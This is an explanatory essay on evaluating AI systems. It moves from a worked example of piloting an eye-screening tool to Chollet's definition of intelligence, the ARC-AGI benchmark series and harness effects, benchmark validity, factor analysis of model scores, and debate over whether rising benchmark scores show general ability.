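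The clinics first test the system on 1,000 recent local photographs that the maker has never had, which specialists label without seeing the system's answers. Suppose the system finds 76 of the 80 diseased eyes and wrongly flags 46 of the 920 healthy ones. It has detected 95 per cent of the diseased eyes, but with only 80 cases the true detection rate could be anywhere from 88 to 99 per cent. The clinics should compare these results with those of their nurses and ophthalmologists on the same photographs.

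Stored photographs are usually the ones somebody thought good enough to keep. In a silent trial, the system therefore runs on every new patient as they arrive, but nobody uses its output and care continues as before. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a test of a sepsis predictor on live hospital data for a similar reason, since the notes on a current patient may be incomplete. Suppose the silent trial shows that 20 per cent of the eye photographs are unreadable. If the clinics referred all of those patients, as in Thailand, the yearly referrals would be

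$$4{,}000 \text{ unreadable} + 1{,}216 \text{ correct alarms} + 736 \text{ false alarms} = 5{,}952$$

Two thirds of the referrals would come from bad photographs. If better lighting reduced the share of unreadable photographs to 5 per cent, referrals would fall to about 3,300, with no change in the system's accuracy.

Nobody has acted on the system's advice yet, so the next step is a supervised pilot. Nurses and patients see the results, and a specialist checks every photograph before a mistake can do harm, as in the prospective Thai study. The pilot shows whether nurses follow the advice and whether patients go to their appointments. With the better lighting, the system would refer about 95 per cent of the people who need treatment. If only 60 per cent of those referred attended, 57 per cent of the people who need treatment would reach a specialist, and the clinics would gain more from paying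 bus fares than from a better model. The clinics should start using the system in random order, so that they can compare the number of patients treated in time with and without it.

If the pilot goes well, the specialists no longer need to check every photograph, but they have to keep rereading a random sample of those the system clears. The hospital will discover false alarms when it examines the patients, but a missed case may go unnoticed until the patient loses sight. About one in 220 cleared photographs would be a missed case, so a sample of 500 would contain only two or three. It would take about 4,000 to expect 18, which is enough to notice if the miss rate doubled. The share of unreadable photographs and the attendance rate are much easier to track, and can give an earlier warning that a camera or a clinic's routine has changed. After a software update, the clinics should repeat the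 test on local cases before using the new version. They should also keep the old arrangement with the ophthalmologists ready to use again if the results get worse.

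## From accuracy on a task to intelligence

A clinic can decide whether to use an eye-screening system without asking whether it is intelligent. The question matters to people who take a high score as a sign that a system could also do work it hasn't been tested on. That inference is often sound for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have been able to learn it, and the same ability helps with learning other things. But a chess program may have got its skill in a way that helps with nothing else.

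### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach whatever level of skill they want by building in enough knowledge or using enough training data. IBM's engineers built chess knowledge into Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

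Chollet's simplest example is a program that stores game situations with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and plays its move. With enough data it could master any video game, but it could still cope only with situations close to those it had stored.

He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the definition as a ratio: the speed of learning, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning needed. Without its weighting terms, Chollet's own formula is roughly

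$$\text{intelligence} = \underset{\text{tasks in scope}}{\text{average}}\left[\text{skill} \times \frac{G}{P + E}\right]$$

The quantities come from algorithmic information theory, in which an object's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Here, "the solution" means the shortest program that reaches a given level of skill on the task.

- $P$, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning.
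- $E$, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives while it practises, relative to the length of the solution. If the system fails to learn something and has to meet it again, it counts again.
- $G$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing from the system's starting state and from the simplest program that handles the training examples.

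Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge, $P = 0.1$, and reach the same skill, 0.9, on a task with $G = 0.5$. Their accuracy scores would be the same. But if the first needs experience of 0.4 and the second needs 4.4, the first gets $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$ and the second gets $0.45/4.5 = 0.1$.

### A lookup table with a perfect score

A table that stores all 10,000 MNIST test images with their labels scores 100 per cent on that test, but it has no entry for one of those images shifted a pixel to the left. $P$ is 1 if the developer typed in the labels, and $E$ is 1 if the program copied them during training. Either way, nothing is left to work out, so $G$ is 0 and the formula gives an intelligence of zero.

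A program that labels a digit by finding the nearest stored image, like the one in Chollet's example, is harder to dismiss. Using only the official training images, it gets about 97 per cent of the test digits right. It can generalise a little, but how far a new image can differ from the stored ones and still be recognised depends on the rule for comparing images, not on how many images developers add.

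Any intelligence in the table came from the people who labelled the digits. Chollet makes the same point about an engineer who solves an IQ-test puzzle and writes the answer as a program. The program is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument against the idea that good conversation proves intelligence. He imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a stored list of all sensible conversations.

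Block's machine could not exist because its list would be far too long, and this limits what the example can prove. A grid of 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, the largest that Chollet's test uses, can take $10^{900}$ forms, too many to store an answer for each. A system that does well on unseen items from a space that large must be using some rule much shorter than a table, though the rule may still be a shortcut. The lookup table shows that success on one fixed, known test does not establish intelligence. It does not settle what we should infer from success on problems that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

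### Objections to the definition

Most buyers don't care how a system acquired its skill. An office gains as much from a digit reader that needed a million examples as from one that needed ten. Chollet agrees that skill is a perfectly appropriate measure when the system only has to do the task exactly as specified. Learning efficiently starts to matter when the forms change and the office has only a few dozen examples of the new ones.

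The definition also differs from ordinary usage. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. A mathematician who learns slowly and then proves a great theorem seems intelligent, but the formula would penalise the slow learning.

Language models raise a further difficulty because it isn't obvious what counts as the system. The trillions of words in pretraining are experience if the system is the training procedure, but prior knowledge if it is the finished model. But $P$ counts only knowledge that helps with the task at hand, so under the formula a finished model could score low on school arithmetic, which appears many times in its training data, and high on a game unlike anything in that data.

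Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Using it also requires choosing which tasks are in scope, and Chollet chose tasks that matter to humans. He did not present his definition as the only valid one, and he wanted it to guide the design of tests.

Some people see this as changing the standard whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever a computer learned to do something clever, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that no single known task was ever the right goal, because intelligence lies in the process of acquiring skills. His answer is consistent, but it obliges him to say what kind of result would count as evidence of intelligence, and he proposed a test in the same paper.

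### ARC-AGI, version by version

Each puzzle in the test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to control the priors by requiring only knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. He controlled experience by making every puzzle different and keeping the scored ones private.

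| Version | Format | Early result | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | About 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Harder grid puzzles | 24% (2025 contest) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | Below 1% (March 2026) | 100% |

The latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the early ones from the history of the series in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In the first contest, 913 teams competed, and the winner searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. For several years, larger language models made little difference. Then in 2024 a team reached 53.5 per cent by continuing to train its model during the test. OpenAI's o3 did much better by reasoning at length before answering, but it cost about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 cost about $12 a puzzle,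 although much of the saving came from making fewer attempts in parallel.

People spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version of ARC-AGI and five minutes on one from the second. Teams in the ARC-AGI-2 contest must run their systems offline with limited computing power. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winning team scored 24.03 per cent, at $0.20 a puzzle. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the next contest with 91.25 per cent and that three other teams passed 85 per cent.

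Some of this progress seems to come from extensive practice, which the test was designed to keep from helping. When ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 puzzles written as grids of numbers, the model's reasoning translated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name. ARC Prize believes that developers, deliberately or not, have trained models on so many similar puzzles that little in the private ones is new. Developers can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning. Gemini's use of the colour code is good evidence that it had already seen ARC puzzles, but not of how much this raised its score.

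For the third version, the foundation set up a small game studio. Each game has at least six levels, and the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. To check that two games were really different, the designers looked for one program that solved both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also ran random play for a million steps to make sure that luck alone could not get a player through any level after the first.

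The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a person. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that kept its hidden reasoning, at a cost of $18,817, and 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software, at a cost of $26,098. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none, when the software kept its reasoning.

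The choice of software can also decide which model leads. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent when it kept its reasoning. Faisal reports that on the standard software it scored 70.3 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent.

ARC Prize found that, in a high-scoring run that kept its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure, it learned the games more efficiently than a typical person. But the measure doesn't count the reasoning between moves, or the data and computation used in training. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The ranking of people and machines therefore depends on which resource the tester counts, and the full denominator in Chollet's formula would include much that ARC-AGI-3 leaves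 out.

ARC Prize says it warned at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but declines to call the model AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals. That is reasonable, although one of the foundation's expectations was wrong. It thought efficiency in actions would keep separating people from machines, but Astra beat the human baseline within months of the launch. In its spring 2026 paper, the foundation also described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation as "still well outside our reach". A fourth version of the benchmark, due in early 2027, will test for the invention of new ideas.

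### Whether any benchmark can stand for general ability

The ARC-AGI series tries to measure general ability with a better test. Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite dataset can measure it. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. He walks through rooms of oddly grouped objects until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

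Raji and colleagues think that ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, resemble the museum. Researchers treated progress on them as progress in seeing or in understanding language, but nobody had derived their contents from a theory of those abilities. The makers used what was available and interested them, and their choices reflect a particular time and place. A larger collection would have the same problem. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for the specific tasks they describe, and also examine systems in other ways, such as audits and error analysis.

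A finite dataset can be enough to measure accuracy on a task. There are endless ways to write a seven, but 10,000 digits can still give a good estimate because they come from a population that somebody can describe and sample. Nobody can sample "everything a mind can do" in the same way, because there is no list of what it includes and no record of how often each item occurs. An average score over any set of tasks therefore depends on which tasks were chosen.

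Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, take a less absolute position. Like Freiesleben and Zezulka, they start from the claim someone wants to make, and they ask for more evidence for the claim that a model can reason in general than for the claim that it can answer mathematics questions. They adapt five kinds of validity from psychological testing, which can also be applied to the claim that a high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows a general ability to learn.

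| Validity | Question | Evidence from ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the ability? | They require exploration and planning, but only in small games with fixed rules |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with a separate measure that matters? | GPT-6 Astra did not improve on its predecessor in one broad index |
| Construct | Does the score behave as a theory of the ability predicts? | Astra learned from few actions; the theory also predicts quick learning outside games |
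| External | Does the result hold under other conditions? | The score fell from 99.9 to 62.7 per cent with different software |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Developers gain from training models on similar games |

The entry on criterion validity comes from a comparison that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 61 points on its Intelligence Index, five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's published score was 99.9 per cent and Sol's was 7.8 per cent, but the two were tested with different software, so the real difference was smaller. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much Sol gained when the company let it keep its reasoning and compress long conversations.

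### The factor that benchmarks have in common

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so Raji and colleagues' objection is not decisive. In ARC Prize's list for June to November 2026, 37 models have scores on both of the first two ARC-AGI versions, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.86. That is unsurprising because both versions consist of grid puzzles, but researchers also find strong correlations between tests with little in common.

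Psychologists met the same pattern in people more than a century ago and developed factor analysis to describe it. Let $z_{mb}$ be the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, in standard deviations above or below the average model. The simplest version assumes that

$$z_{mb} = \lambda_b\,g_m + u_{mb}$$

where $g_m$ is the model's level on a common factor, $\lambda_b$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and $u_{mb}$ is everything else that affects the score. If the $u$ terms are independent of one another and of $g$, two benchmarks have a correlation of $\lambda_b\lambda_c$, and $\lambda_b^2$ is the share of the variation on benchmark $b$ that the common factor explains.

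If models' scores on ten benchmarks all have pairwise correlations of 0.8, one factor can explain 80 per cent of the variation on each benchmark. If an eleventh benchmark also has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the ten, models' average scores on the first ten will correlate at about 0.88 with their scores on the new one. A finite set of tests can therefore predict results on a test outside the set, which is the inference Raji and colleagues distrust.

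*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much each question depends on each of several abilities, then repeatedly chooses the question whose answer should be most informative about the model. After 16 questions, the method could predict performance on 112 held-out benchmark tasks with an average error of less than 7 per cent. This is less impressive if the models' scores vary little, because guessing the average would then also work well. An error of that size is also too large to distinguish a score of 99 per cent from one of 99.9 per cent.

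A single factor is seldom enough to describe a model's performance. In 2025 Epoch AI found a second pattern in addition to the general one, and named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most. They did better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their overall level would suggest. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) looks for such patterns in individual questions. For instance, a question about a grandson and his grandfather booking a taxi comes from a test of social stereotypes, but a model also has to keep track of who is who. Wiggers reports in *BenchMIRT* that two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, stood out across 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. A model's reasoning scores are thus a poor guide to whether it will refuse a dangerous request. Safety may itself have more than one dimension, since *Item Response Theory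 for AI Safety* groups safety benchmarks into three clusters.

Factor analysis describes the correlations without explaining them. If developers improve two unrelated abilities every year, and this improvement accounts for four fifths of the variation in each, the abilities will have a correlation of 0.8 across all years but zero among models released in the same year. More computing power, more data, or practice for all the popular tests at once could produce the same effect. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that such correlations can arise without a single underlying ability. If there are many small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random 80 per cent of them, the abilities that any two tests share will produce a correlation of about 0.8.

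The factor also depends on which tests and models went into the analysis. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so a sports scientist would find a common factor, but that factor would not predict how they would manage on the surface of Venus. Similarly, a factor drawn from existing tests can fail to predict results on a new kind of test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 83.9 and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize lists Sonnet at 72.4 per cent and Inkling at 2.6. Different software may account for part of that gap, but nobody could have predicted it from the two earlier scores.

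### "Line Goes Up?" and what followed

In *Line Goes Up?* (February 2025), Fodor concluded that benchmark scores do not reliably indicate the general cognitive abilities of language models. His reasons included contamination, poor quality control and evidence that models failed on altered tasks. GPT-4's accuracy on one set of physics questions fell from 65 to 26 per cent when the questions were freshly generated. ChatGPT changed between 20 and 40 per cent of its answers when researchers reworded the questions.

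Fodor also doubted that harder tests would help. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, human experts did four times as well as non-experts on the hardest items, but only twice as well on the easier ones. Language models scored about the same on both, which suggested to him that they were not solving the questions as people do. FrontierMath's makers had written that its problems demand deep understanding and creative insight. Fodor replied that this might be true only for people. The test checks a final number, not the reasoning behind it, so a model might be guessing the number by a complicated but superficial method.

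Fodor's argument can support the claim that a single score is weak evidence of intelligence, or the separate claim that rising scores reflect no real ability. He argues mainly for the first, but he leans towards the second where he attributes successes to superficial heuristics.

The first claim has held up well. Later audits found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified and in FrontierMath itself. In 2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording their instructions still made some agents do much worse.

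The second has not, at least in mathematics. OpenAI reports that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old claim that loops can always cover every link in a network exactly twice, provided that no single link holds the network together. In September, OpenAI's models proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

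Fodor's objections to FrontierMath do not apply to these results. No training data contained the proofs, because nobody had found them. A model cannot succeed by guessing a final number, because every step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones. The problems mattered to mathematicians long before anyone thought of using them to test machines. FrontierMath scores rose steeply before the models that found the proofs appeared, and that rise is unlikely to have come only from tricks for guessing numbers.

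Suppose a model with broad ability would score above 99 per cent on a well-known test nine times in ten, and a model without it would do so six times in ten because its training included the test questions or practice for them. Such a score would then multiply the odds that a model has broad ability by only 1.5. Ten such scores would multiply the odds by about 58 if they were independent, but they probably aren't, because a company that prepares for one popular test probably prepares for the others. A checked proof of a famous open problem is stronger evidence, because a system without real mathematical ability would almost never produce one.

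Even so, the proofs are mainly evidence about mathematics. We hear more about the problems that AI solves than about those it fails to solve. When Epoch AI chose 68 open problems in advance, GPT-6 Astra solved two. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that the Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. Chollet's definition puts that effort in the denominator, so a system that learns inefficiently can still produce a great achievement. GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades when it scored 7.8 per cent on puzzle games that untrained members of the public can finish. The low score was partly due to the test software, but better software only tripled it.

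*ARC-AGI-3*, by the organisers of the ARC Prize, argues that such unevenness is to be expected because models reason well in fields where they have enough knowledge and a program can check exactly whether an answer is right. Mathematics and much of programming meet both conditions, and developers can use the feedback to train a model on millions of attempts. According to Faisal, the organisers see the proofs as a sign that AI can now search exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. A teacher who has to work out why a pupil is unhappy has no formal statement of the problem and no program to check the answer. The proofs are much weaker evidence about work like that, and the common factor is only as good a guide to it as the tests of similar work used to calculate that factor.
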